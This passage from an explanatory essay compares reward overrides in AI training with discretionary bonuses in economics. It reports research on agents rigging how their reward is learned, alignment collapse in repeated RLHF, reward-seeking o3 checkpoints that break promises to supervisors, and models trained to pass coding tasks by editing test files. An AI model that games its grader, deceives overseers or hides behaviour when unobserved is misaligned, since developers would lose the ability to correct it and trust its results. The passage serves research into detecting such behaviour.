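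The assumption that the designer chose a proxy that works fails if the proxy leads to bad behaviour in the environment it was written for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this is the case in their four tasks. If the proxy leads to a blocked slip road, a method that makes this assumption has to search for a true reward that would justify the blockage, even though nobody would infer that the designer had wanted it.

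Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were writing about reward functions, but the same reasoning can apply to overrides. Suppose a reviewer sets the reward for the middle-position function to zero. She may object to the function because it fails on even-length lists, or because it is so short that she considers it careless. Assume the two explanations start out equally likely, and she overrides 90 per cent of the answers she objects to and 5 per cent of the rest. The function is both wrong and short, so the override has a 90 per cent probability under either explanation, and the odds stay even.

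She then reads a one-line function that calls a library routine and returns the correct median, and she leaves its score unchanged. She would do this 95 per cent of the time if she objects to wrong answers, but only 10 per cent of the time if she objects to short ones. The probability that she objects to wrong answers therefore rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent.

A developer who wants to learn from overrides therefore needs to know which scores reviewers changed and which answers they read and accepted, because an untouched score is evidence of approval only if someone looked at the answer. The calculation also depends on which explanations for the overrides the developer considers. If the reviewer objected to a misleading comment in the code and the developer did not consider that explanation, further overrides may only make the developer more confident in the wrong one.

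### A lasting correction or a changed score

A changed score affects the update from one group of answers, while a learned correction applies to every later output. Its main advantage and main danger are that it also applies to kinds of output that nobody has judged. If the model writes the middle-position function once in 10,000 answers, a run of Xiaomi's size would produce two or three copies per training step. Over 1,000 steps, reviewers would have to find and change about 2,500 scores, whereas one extra test would catch every copy.

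When nobody can write the test, a lasting correction takes much more work. PBRR used 361 comparisons per round for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns. The alternatives needed more for similar results, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting even PBRR's number of judgements from human experts would have been prohibitively expensive. A person might save effort by ranking the runs, since the lockdown comparisons came from pairing each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of another.

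PBRR also trains a new policy after every correction, starting from the reference policy or from random parameters. This removes whatever the previous policy learned from the faulty reward, which an ordinary correction in the middle of a run leaves in place. Restarting is practical in a simulator, but for a large language model it would usually cost far more than the human judgements. A developer would probably continue from a recent checkpoint instead and accept that some behaviour learned from the faulty reward might remain.

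The side effects also differ. Changing a score shifts the advantages of the other answers in its group but has no direct effect after that. A learned correction becomes part of the reward the model is trained to maximise, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake in it, as the decline in the insulin task suggests. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how far the correction reaches, as the second and third terms of PBRR's loss do, and by auditing the model again whenever training runs longer than it did during the repair.

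## How the model responds when it can influence or predict the override

When a reviewer keeps missing the same kind of hack, training favours that hack, even if the model has learned nothing about the reviewer. Other problems arise if the model can affect how people revise its reward, for instance by choosing who reviews its work. A model may also learn to predict what a grader will reward and act on that prediction, whatever its developers intended.

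### Choosing who sets the reward

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what their reward is while trying to maximise it. In its main example, a child asks one of her parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as her goal. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the banker goal is worth 10 to her and the doctor goal is worth 1. How much she can control the outcome depends on what she expects her parents to say.

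| What the child expects | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

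A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, π its policy, and P(R | h) the probability that the process gives to reward function R after that history. The process is unriggable if the average

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy, and stays so from any point partway through the episode. In the last row of the table, the average is the banker reward if the child asks her mother and the doctor reward if she asks her father, so she is really choosing her own goal. In the middle row, it is half of each whomever she asks.

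An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. Facts about the environment, μ, settle which reward is right, and the agent can only discover those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree, asking either of them tells the child which answer was already right. In the middle row, the mother might be about to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child's choice of which parent to ask then decides her career, although she cannot know in advance which answer each will give.

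A coding agent could influence the override if it could choose which of two reviewers decides the tests that set its score. Suppose the agent is writing a median function and can earn 10 points if the reviewer keeps the existing tests, which use only odd-length lists, but 1 point if she adds harder ones. If it knows that one reviewer is lenient and the other strict, it can choose the lenient one to get the easier tests. If both apply the same standard, its choice only lets it learn what that standard is. If it can't predict what either reviewer will do, it can't improve its odds by choosing between them, but its choice may still determine which tests apply.

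An agent can exploit an unriggable process too. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays White or Black depending on a coin toss and earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. The chance that it is rewarded for a White win is still one half, which makes the process unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so swapping raises the program's expected reward.

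Worse, an agent in a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose that asking her mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point whichever career she then pursues. If the child knows what both parents will say, she still asks her mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point she would get after asking her father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never involves such a loss.

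### Taking the decision out of the agent's hands

They propose basing the reward on what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. They illustrate this with a reward written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward someone wrote there an hour ago, it cannot influence that reward. If it must maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is no evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

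The researchers tested this in a grid of 12 squares with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. The agent started next to a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father was one step away and the mother two, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent took its goal from whichever parent it asked first and, until it asked, counted each goal at half its value. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. The researchers treated this as the correct goal for both agents.

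| Expected answers | Counterfactual agent | Ordinary agent, by its own count | Ordinary agent, by the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only the conversation would set its goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. When the answers were unpredictable, it asked the father because he was closer, so it often pursued the wrong goal.

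These are toy problems whose rules the researchers wrote to show particular incentives, so they provide little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The second case has a counterpart in office work, where an agent that expects a clarification to make its task harder does better by not asking for one.

Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process that people can modify while it runs, as they do with overrides, will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers would have to settle in advance how the reward depends on the facts, but they use overrides largely because they did not foresee some of those facts. Developers can partly remedy this by keeping the choice of reviewer out of the agent's control, for example with a fixed rota. The agent could then not pick a lenient reviewer, but it could still try to persuade the one it gets.

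### Why ordinary training gives less reason to steer

The agents in the grid earned reward within the same episode in which they asked a parent. Language model training, however, usually treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). Suppose a comment in the model's code persuades an engineer not to add a new test next week. Later answers may earn more reward because of it, but the update for the answer containing the comment does not include that gain. Training that optimises reward within one episode therefore gives the model no direct incentive to shape later revisions of the reward.

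The incentive returns if the revision happens before the episode ends. In a long coding session, the model might ask a user what counts as finished, and a grader might then score the work against the user's reply. The model could earn more by phrasing the question so that the user sets an easier standard. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that should ask a user for a secret password but earns its reward when the user enters the right one, so it has a reason to reveal the password.

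A model that had acquired longer-term aims in some other way might also try to influence its developers without any such incentive.

### When the model's answers retrain its reward model

A model can influence its later rewards through its training data, even without an incentive to do so. Developers often repeat the cycle of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the model again. The model's answers in one round therefore help determine its rewards in the next.

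Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what the standard update leaves out. They treat the model as a leader whose answers determine the data, and the reward model as a follower that fits itself to that data. A model that took the follower's response into account would maximise

r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

where r is the current reward for answer y to prompt x. I is the shift in the reward model's parameters if y had slightly more weight in its training data, and ḡ is the direction of shift that would raise the model's average reward fastest. The second term, which they call parameter steering, is positive if learning from y would make the reward model more generous to the model. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed and uses only r.

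Adding this term looks like an invitation to choose the lenient parent. Gauthier and colleagues argue that it can do the opposite, and the simplified version they use in most of their experiments shows why:

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

U is the answer's true worth, which the labels are assumed to reflect, and ‖∇r‖² measures how much the answer's score would move if the reward model trained on it. When the reward model overrates an answer, a new label will lower its score, so the term is negative. Suppose the reward model gives the middle-position function 0.9 when it is worth 0.2, and gives a correct function 0.7 when it is worth 0.9. If ‖∇r‖² is 1 for both and the correction has a weight of 0.5, their scores become 0.55 and 0.80, so the correct function now scores higher.

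The model in this theory chooses which answers people label, but it cannot change the standard they judge by, whereas the child could choose the judge. If a model can also mislead its labellers, which Wen and colleagues found RLHF can teach it to do, then U in the formula is only what the labellers believe. The correction would then favour an answer that fools them more than the reward model has learned to expect.

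Without the correction, training moves the model towards answers that the reward model overrates. The next round of labels may correct those scores, but by then the model has begun to exploit errors elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the standard method approached the best behaviour and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it.

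The outcome depended heavily on the reward model and its data. A larger network mostly eliminated the collapse without any correction. Increasing the memory of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every example since the start brought the standard method close to the best behaviour. The theory assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution with no flat or downward-curving directions around it, but this assumption failed at all 81 points checked.

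They then trained a language model with one billion parameters, using another language model in place of human labellers. A third model compared the results on 817 questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The corrected model won 63 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. However, this version of the correction chose among the model's answers using the simulated labeller's preferences, which the standard method did not have at that stage. A more practical version estimated the reward model's errors from how its scores had changed after the latest retraining. In a single training run, it had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

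Repeated retraining often reduces overoptimisation, even without a correction. Overoptimisation occurs when the score from the reward model used in training rises without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, using much smaller reward models to supply the training reward and a large one in place of people to measure quality. Overoptimisation tended to fall from round to round, but the gains shrank after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained under every method. Pooling the preference data from all rounds helped most. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was also dependable, while models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

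Collapse therefore seems to be a risk of particular set-ups rather than the usual result of retraining. Both studies give developers a reason to keep old judgements when they add new ones. A reward model that learns only from the latest overrides may stop penalising an older hack, and the model being trained can then return to it.

Ackermann and colleagues reuse old judgements without collecting any new ones. They retrain the reward model with more weight on comparisons between answers that the current model is likely to write:

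weight = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here π is the current model and π₀ is the model that wrote the answers. In a summarisation task, this method raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent.

The reweighting may explain only part of the improvement. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which reduces a weight of a million to about 1.01. They also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the model's previous version instead of its starting point. With one run per variant, standard training won 59.6 per cent of comparisons, the new penalty alone 67.5 per cent, and the full method 71.7 per cent.

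### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can benefit from knowing what its grader rewards without influencing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has a representation of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it thinks will be rewarded. The grader might be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release. The definition covers models that pursue a grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

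Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which is a behaviour. A model might hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model might behave perfectly as long as it believes its grader rewards good behaviour.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the difference. In one transcript, a user asks an o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, and stray metadata in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model decides in its reasoning to give an even number and answers 4. But a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and it may recognise a planted message as a test.

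The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and a developer that preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

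The documents must set the grader and the developer against each other. Otherwise, a model can explain its choice of the grader's style as a way of pleasing the developer. In earlier tests with documents about only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

The grader gap measures which side the model takes:

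grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer does not − rate of f when the developer prefers f and the grader does not

Here f is any feature of the output, such as comprehensions. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap. Users or a fictional EU law can replace the developer in the same calculation. Averages across tasks use the difference in log-odds, because a feature that already appears in nearly every answer can rise by only a few percentage points.

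The researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training on top of an existing lean in that direction. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the size of a gap is less trustworthy than a change in it.

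### A gap that grew during training

Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at four checkpoints in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. They averaged it over 14 sets of coding tasks and three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the developer.

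That contrast makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since they would then have responded more strongly to the other parties too. Some documents may have been more persuasive than others, but that would not explain the increase, because every checkpoint learned from the same kind of material. The increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks. Results were mixed on the other two, which included the more realistic programming exercises.

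Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the work. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

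| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first condition, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the second condition, where the model became honest after learning that honesty was rewarded, even though the documents said its developers wanted the task finished. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because all of them drew attention to honesty. A second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

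Training a model to hack had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. The one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests the models had learned something broader than that specific hack. Redwood had already noticed that the first model began hacking more readily than the second.

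All of this evidence depends on beliefs that the researchers put into the models. Fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs, although the researchers saw no clear sign that the models doubted the documents. They also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked, so a small gap in some other model could mean that the model did not adopt the beliefs. The o3 results come from intermediate checkpoints of a single run, before any safety training, and do not show how the released model behaved. Most of the tasks were short, and only two tested honesty.

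### A changed belief or a changed aim

Suppose an engineer adds the missing even-length test, and two models that used to return the middle entry start writing correct median functions. One has learned that people who ask for a median want it to work on every list, while the other has learned that the grader now checks lists of even length. Both models get the same score, so the correction looks equally successful to the developer. They may behave differently on the next task if the second model believes that nobody will check its work.

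An override can thus change what a model believes its grader rewards without changing its aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the study, that training against bad behaviour may do this. In the honesty test, one copy of the model broke its promise 9 per cent of the time, while the other, from the same checkpoint, broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. A developer who saw only the first copy might mistakenly conclude that the model had become honest.

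The comparison with an override is imperfect because the researchers designed the documents to change only the model's beliefs, whereas an override changes the reward behind an update, which could also alter the model's aims. The study did not measure the gap before and after developers corrected a reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders, but they describe this support as preliminary.

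Developers usually correct a wrong lesson by adding cases in which it gives the wrong answer. For example, they can add lists of even length to correct a faulty method of computing medians. Reward-seeking is much harder to correct this way, because a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards will earn full reward in every new case. When it predicts wrongly, the update may simply teach it to predict better. Seeing an explanation of the override may also improve its predictions.

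This matters because graders do not check everything developers care about, which is why developers override rewards. After correcting a reward, developers can test the behaviour in settings where the model has reason to believe the corrected grader is absent. They can also measure the grader gap before and after the correction. If hacking falls while the gap stays large, the model may have learned only what the new grader checks.

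Højmark and colleagues also suggest watching the gap throughout training, since a sudden rise might mean that a grader has begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended. Nobody has yet shown that this works during a real training run. More capable models may also learn to recognise instilled beliefs and hide how they would otherwise behave.

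## Fixed formulas and discretion in the economics of pay

Employers had trouble with faulty automatic scores long before AI developers did. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) collect several examples in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. The food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so managers shifted shipment dates and prepaid for services to show steady growth. At Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, salespeople earned commission only when a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. Lawsuits accused them of overstating customers' past usage to sell larger subscriptions. The retailer Sears paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary work. Sears abolished the plan in 1992.

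An employer can let a supervisor's judgement, rather than a formula, settle some or all of a worker's pay. The worker then has to trust the employer to judge honestly, because she can go to court over an unpaid commission but not over a supervisor's opinion that her work was poor.

### A formula, a judgement and a promise

Baker and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1994) model one employer and one worker over many periods. In each period the worker chooses an effort level a, which is also her probability of success. Success is worth 1 to the employer. Effort costs the worker a², with the model's cost parameter set to 1 here. The value the two create, a − a², reaches its maximum of 0.25 at a = 0.5.

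The employer and the worker can both see whether the worker has succeeded, but neither could prove it to a court. A court can verify only a second measure, which records a success with probability μa, where a is the worker's effort. The factor μ changes from day to day, with an average of 1 and a variance of v. The higher μ is, the more likely a given level of effort is to be recorded as a success. The worker knows μ before she chooses her effort, but the employer does not.

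Suppose the employer pays a bonus β whenever the measure records a success. The worker then chooses a = μβ/2, and the average value created is

β/2 − β²(1 + v)/4

The average value is highest when β = 1/(1 + v), where it equals 0.25/(1 + v). For example, if μ is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the rest, v is 0.25 and the best bonus is 0.8. The worker then chooses an effort of 0.2 on the hard days and 0.6 on the easy ones, although 0.5 would be best on both. The value averages 0.20. The best bonus is smaller when the measure is more distorted, because a large bonus would lead to too much effort on the easy days.

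A discretionary bonus of 1 for true success does better. The worker chooses 0.5 every day and the pair create the full 0.25. But once she has succeeded, the employer already has the benefit and can save 1 by claiming that she failed. Baker and colleagues assume that she would never trust a discretionary bonus again after that, though she would still work for a formula. By keeping the promise, the employer gains the difference between 0.25 and 0.25/(1 + v) in every later period. At a discount rate of r per period, a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 1/r today, so keeping the promise pays if

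r ≤ 0.25 − 0.25/(1 + v)

The base salary does not affect this comparison. The employer sets it just high enough for the worker to take the job, so her outside wage adds the same amount to the employer's costs whether it keeps the promise or breaks it.

### How a better formula can make discretion unworkable

When v is 1, the employer can credibly promise the full discretionary bonus at any discount rate up to 12.5 per cent. The limit falls to 5 per cent when v is 0.25 and to about 1.2 per cent when v is 0.05. An employer with a good formula can still pay by that formula after breaking its promise, so the worker has less reason to believe the promise.

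Above the limit, the employer can still promise a smaller discretionary bonus, b, and pay a formula bonus alongside it. From the equations of Baker and colleagues, the largest credible promise is

b = 2 − 4r(1 + v)/v

as long as this lies between 0 and 1, and the best formula bonus to go with it is (1 − b)/(1 + v). A partial promise remains possible up to twice the discount rates given above. The table applies these equations to an employer with a discount rate of 8 per cent.

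| Distortion of the measure, v | Value with the formula alone | Credible discretionary bonus | Formula bonus alongside it | Value with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.232 |
| 0.05 | 0.238 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.238 |

Total value is highest for the employer with the most distorted measure. Reducing the distortion from 1 to 0.25 makes the formula much more useful by itself, but it also cuts the credible discretionary bonus by more than half, and the total value falls. At 0.05, the formula is so good that no discretionary bonus is credible.

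The result assumes that the supervisor's judgement is perfect, that the worker never forgives, and that the employer can return to a formula immediately after being caught cheating. If a broken promise also made workers distrust the formula, for instance because they expected the employer to raise the targets, returning to it would be worth less and discretion would be easier to sustain.

### When each needs the other

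The effect reverses when the formula is too poor to be worth using by itself, because an employer who breaks its word then has to shut down. Improving the formula no longer makes breaking its word more attractive, since the employer would never use the formula alone. The improvement only makes the continuing relationship more valuable, so the employer has more to lose.

Baker and colleagues give an example in which effort costs 3a², the worker could earn 0.02 elsewhere, and the discount rate is 9 per cent. No discretionary bonus is credible alone at that rate, and no formula is profitable alone if v is above about 3.2. Together they can work for v up to about 10.3. If v is 5, for example, the formula alone would lose 0.006 per period. Combining a formula bonus of about 0.08 with a discretionary bonus of about 0.54 earns the employer a profit of roughly 0.05, just enough to make the promised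 discretionary bonus worth paying.

Baker and colleagues also look for the pattern in real companies. Workers at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating. The bonuses came to half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, so the company would have been strongly tempted to withhold them. They suggest that the piece rates made the workforce so productive that the company had too much to lose by breaking its trust. When investors bought the lawn-care company O.M. Scott from a conglomerate, they introduced sharper financial targets and at the same time based half of the top managers' bonuses on personal goals that a superior assessed. At IBM, falling profits made the future relationship between the company and its employees less valuable. Employees stopped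 believing the promise of lifetime employment, and IBM turned to measured results for each business unit.

These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it. A well-run company might sustain both good piece rates and honest supervisors without either depending on the other, and the buyout of O.M. Scott changed much more than the bonus plan.

### Overriding a formula or doing without one

A contract can leave room for judgement in two ways. It can set a formula but allow departures from it afterwards, or it can name the criteria and leave their weights open until the results are known. The accounting researchers Höppe and Moers studied both approaches in top executives' contracts and treat them as solutions to different problems.

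Letting a board override a pay formula mainly reduces the manager's risk. Suppose an earthquake closes a factory and earnings collapse. The manager could not have predicted it, and it doesn't change what she should have done that year, but the formula cuts her bonus anyway. If she knows the board will restore the bonus, she needs less extra pay to accept a risky job.

Open weights, which researchers call subjective weights, address a mismatch between the formula and the aim. Suppose a new competitor appears in March and the manager can see that keeping customers now matters more than cutting costs. A formula written in January would still reward cost cuts. If the board instead sets the weights in December, she has a reason to act on what she learned in March.

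*Discretion in Managerial Bonus Pools* (Ederhof, Rajan and Reichelstein, 2010), a survey of this research, reports that Höppe and Moers found override options more often in contracts that used a single earnings measure and in industries with highly variable results. Subjective weights were more common at companies with volatile share prices. These findings fit the distinction, although variable results and volatile share prices are closely related and might reflect either problem.

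Baker and colleagues analyse an intermediate case, in which the employer learns afterwards how distorted the measure was and adjusts the bonus to match. In the example with easy and hard days, the ideal bonus for a recorded success is 1/μ, or 0.67 on an easy day and 2 on a hard one. If the whole bonus is left to the employer's judgement, the promise is credible only at discount rates up to 2.5 per cent, because at higher rates the employer would be tempted to withhold the 2. If the contract guarantees 0.67 for every recorded success, the employer needs to promise only the remaining 1.33 on hard days, and the limit rises to 3.75 per cent. An employer with a higher discount rate does best to guarantee more than 0.67, which overpays on easy days but leaves less to promise on hard ones.

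In this model, judgement only adds to the pay set by the formula, because a court would enforce the guaranteed part. Most published overrides in AI training instead take a reward away from an output that the formula accepted.

### What managers do with discretion

Discretion is common in executive pay. Ederhof and colleagues report that in Murphy and Oyer's sample of companies, 70 per cent of boards had discretion over how to divide the bonus pool among individuals and 42 per cent over its total size. About a third of the companies had overridden the original bonus formula after reviewing other, subjective information.

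At least some of these decisions seem to draw on real knowledge. In a separate study, Ederhof found that bonuses paid to executives beyond what their formula called for helped to predict the company's later financial performance. Favouritism alone would not be expected to produce that pattern.

Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Determinants and effects of subjectivity in incentives*, studied 526 department managers in 250 car dealerships. Owners relied more on subjective bonuses where the dealership invested heavily in intangibles with a long-term payoff and where departments depended on each other, since a department's own figures tend to miss both. Owners also used these bonuses more when a manager would lose a lot by missing a difficult target and when the business was making a loss. Dealerships therefore used discretion to correct for faulty measures and to protect people from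 bad luck. Chicago Booth's *Forget about CEOs, how Should We Pay Employees?* (2013) adds that discretionary bonuses were more likely where managers could more easily manipulate the numbers.

The bonuses had larger effects on pay satisfaction, productivity and profitability when the manager had been at the dealership longer. Gibbs and colleagues see this as a sign that discretion works better when there is trust, as the theory predicts. Alternatively, managers who felt badly treated may have already left, so that those with long tenure were those whom discretion had suited.

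In a 2003 study summarised by the accounting professor James R. Martin, Ittner, Larcker and Meyer followed a plan at an international retail bank over several years. The bank used a balanced scorecard, a set of financial and other measures meant to give a rounded picture of performance, and let supervisors decide how to weigh them. Supervisors ignored some of the measures, considered factors that were not on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave most weight to financial results. They did not give more weight to the non-financial measures that better predicted those results, although predicting them was a large part of the reason for having such measures. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

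The supervisors may sometimes have had good reasons for changing the criteria, but a branch manager could not easily tell a good reason from a bad one. A bonus cannot direct people's effort if they don't know what will count toward it.

Supervisors at a large internal audit organisation could adjust managers' measured results up or down, which is the closest match to a reviewer changing individual scores. Woods (2008), in *Subjective Adjustments to Objective Performance Measures*, examined 434 such measures for 111 audit managers in 12 divisions and found both benefits and drawbacks.

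Supervisors also tend to rate people too generously and too much alike. Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found both tendencies were more common when information about an employee was hard to gather and when the manager and employee had a close relationship. Employees whose managers gave everyone similar ratings improved less afterwards, as one would expect if good work earns little more than mediocre work. Generous ratings were followed by better performance. Bol attributes this to generosity making the system seem fairer, which motivates people, though managers may also be generous to employees they correctly expect to improve.

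The rating also depends on who gives it. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service company differed widely in how they rated subordinates of similar quality. If employees know their supervisor's tastes, they will work to satisfy them. *Biased Supervision* shows, in a theoretical model, that pay based on the judgement of a supervisor who favours certain tasks distorts effort in the same way as pay based on a faulty measure. Basing pay on both the judgement and the measure can reduce the distortion, but does not always remove it.

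### Bonus pools

Some employers deal with the temptation to break a promise by fixing the total payout in advance. Suppose a company commits to paying four managers a total of £100,000. A director who gives one of them less must give the others more, so she saves nothing by pretending that someone did badly. The managers can therefore believe her judgement even if they expect never to work for her again.

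The health insurer Aetna set executive bonuses in roughly this way in 2007. It based the size of the bonus pool on measured results, with financial performance counting for 55 per cent and three other goals for the rest. A board committee then set each executive's bonus after a subjective review.

With only one worker, any money withheld has to go to an outsider. MacLeod showed that the best such scheme pays the worker the full amount unless the supervisor's assessment is the worst possible, so it hardly distinguishes between levels of performance. Sharing a pool among several workers avoids giving money away, but each worker's pay then depends partly on how well the others do.

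A bonus pool removes the employer's reason to lie, but the person dividing it may still judge carelessly. Ederhof and colleagues survey several experiments on this. One found that pools improved efficiency when the employer could decide the shares but not the total. Another found that managers tended to split the pool evenly and to rely too heavily on measures a contract could have used anyway. In a third, supervisors were willing to bear a personal cost to divide the pool in an informed way when fairness mattered to them.

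### Does the comparison hold for a model in training?

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that reward functions fail for many of the same reasons contracts do. The people who write them cannot foresee every situation, and covering even the ones they foresee would take too much work. Some things that matter cannot be included, in a contract because a court could not verify them, and in a reward function because no known training method can learn them. Sometimes designers deliberately leave a gap because they expect to know more later. A test suite with no test for lists of even length is an incomplete contract in this sense, and developers who audit their environments every few days are completing such contracts as they go.

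Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe misspecified rewards as routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. This part of the comparison is convincing, so a developer should plan for overrides from the start and set aside people and time for them, as companies plan to review a bonus formula every year.

People also fill gaps in contracts without being told. If an employer pays someone for each box she carries across a room and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. The contract does not mention vases, but she knows that breaking one would be wrong and that she would be held responsible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast her with a robot that receives a reward only for boxes and ignores the vase. Today's language models learn from text that people avoid breaking vases, so missing knowledge is less of a problem than it was in 2018. Training can still override what a model would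 otherwise do, as when the model Wong and colleagues trained learned to replace its tests.

The rest of the economic model fits AI training less well. A worker has interests of her own before an employer offers her anything. She would rather not work hard, and she could take another job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that an AI system's goals come from its designer, and that designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward. They argue that a conflict still arises when the stated reward differs from what people want, because the system will then do whatever scores well, even when that is worse for people. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison by treating an action and its reward as a contract that a language model implicitly accepts or rejects, with rejection meaning that training fails to produce the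 desired output. But failing to learn is different from turning down an offer, because the model has no other job to take and the developer can keep training it.

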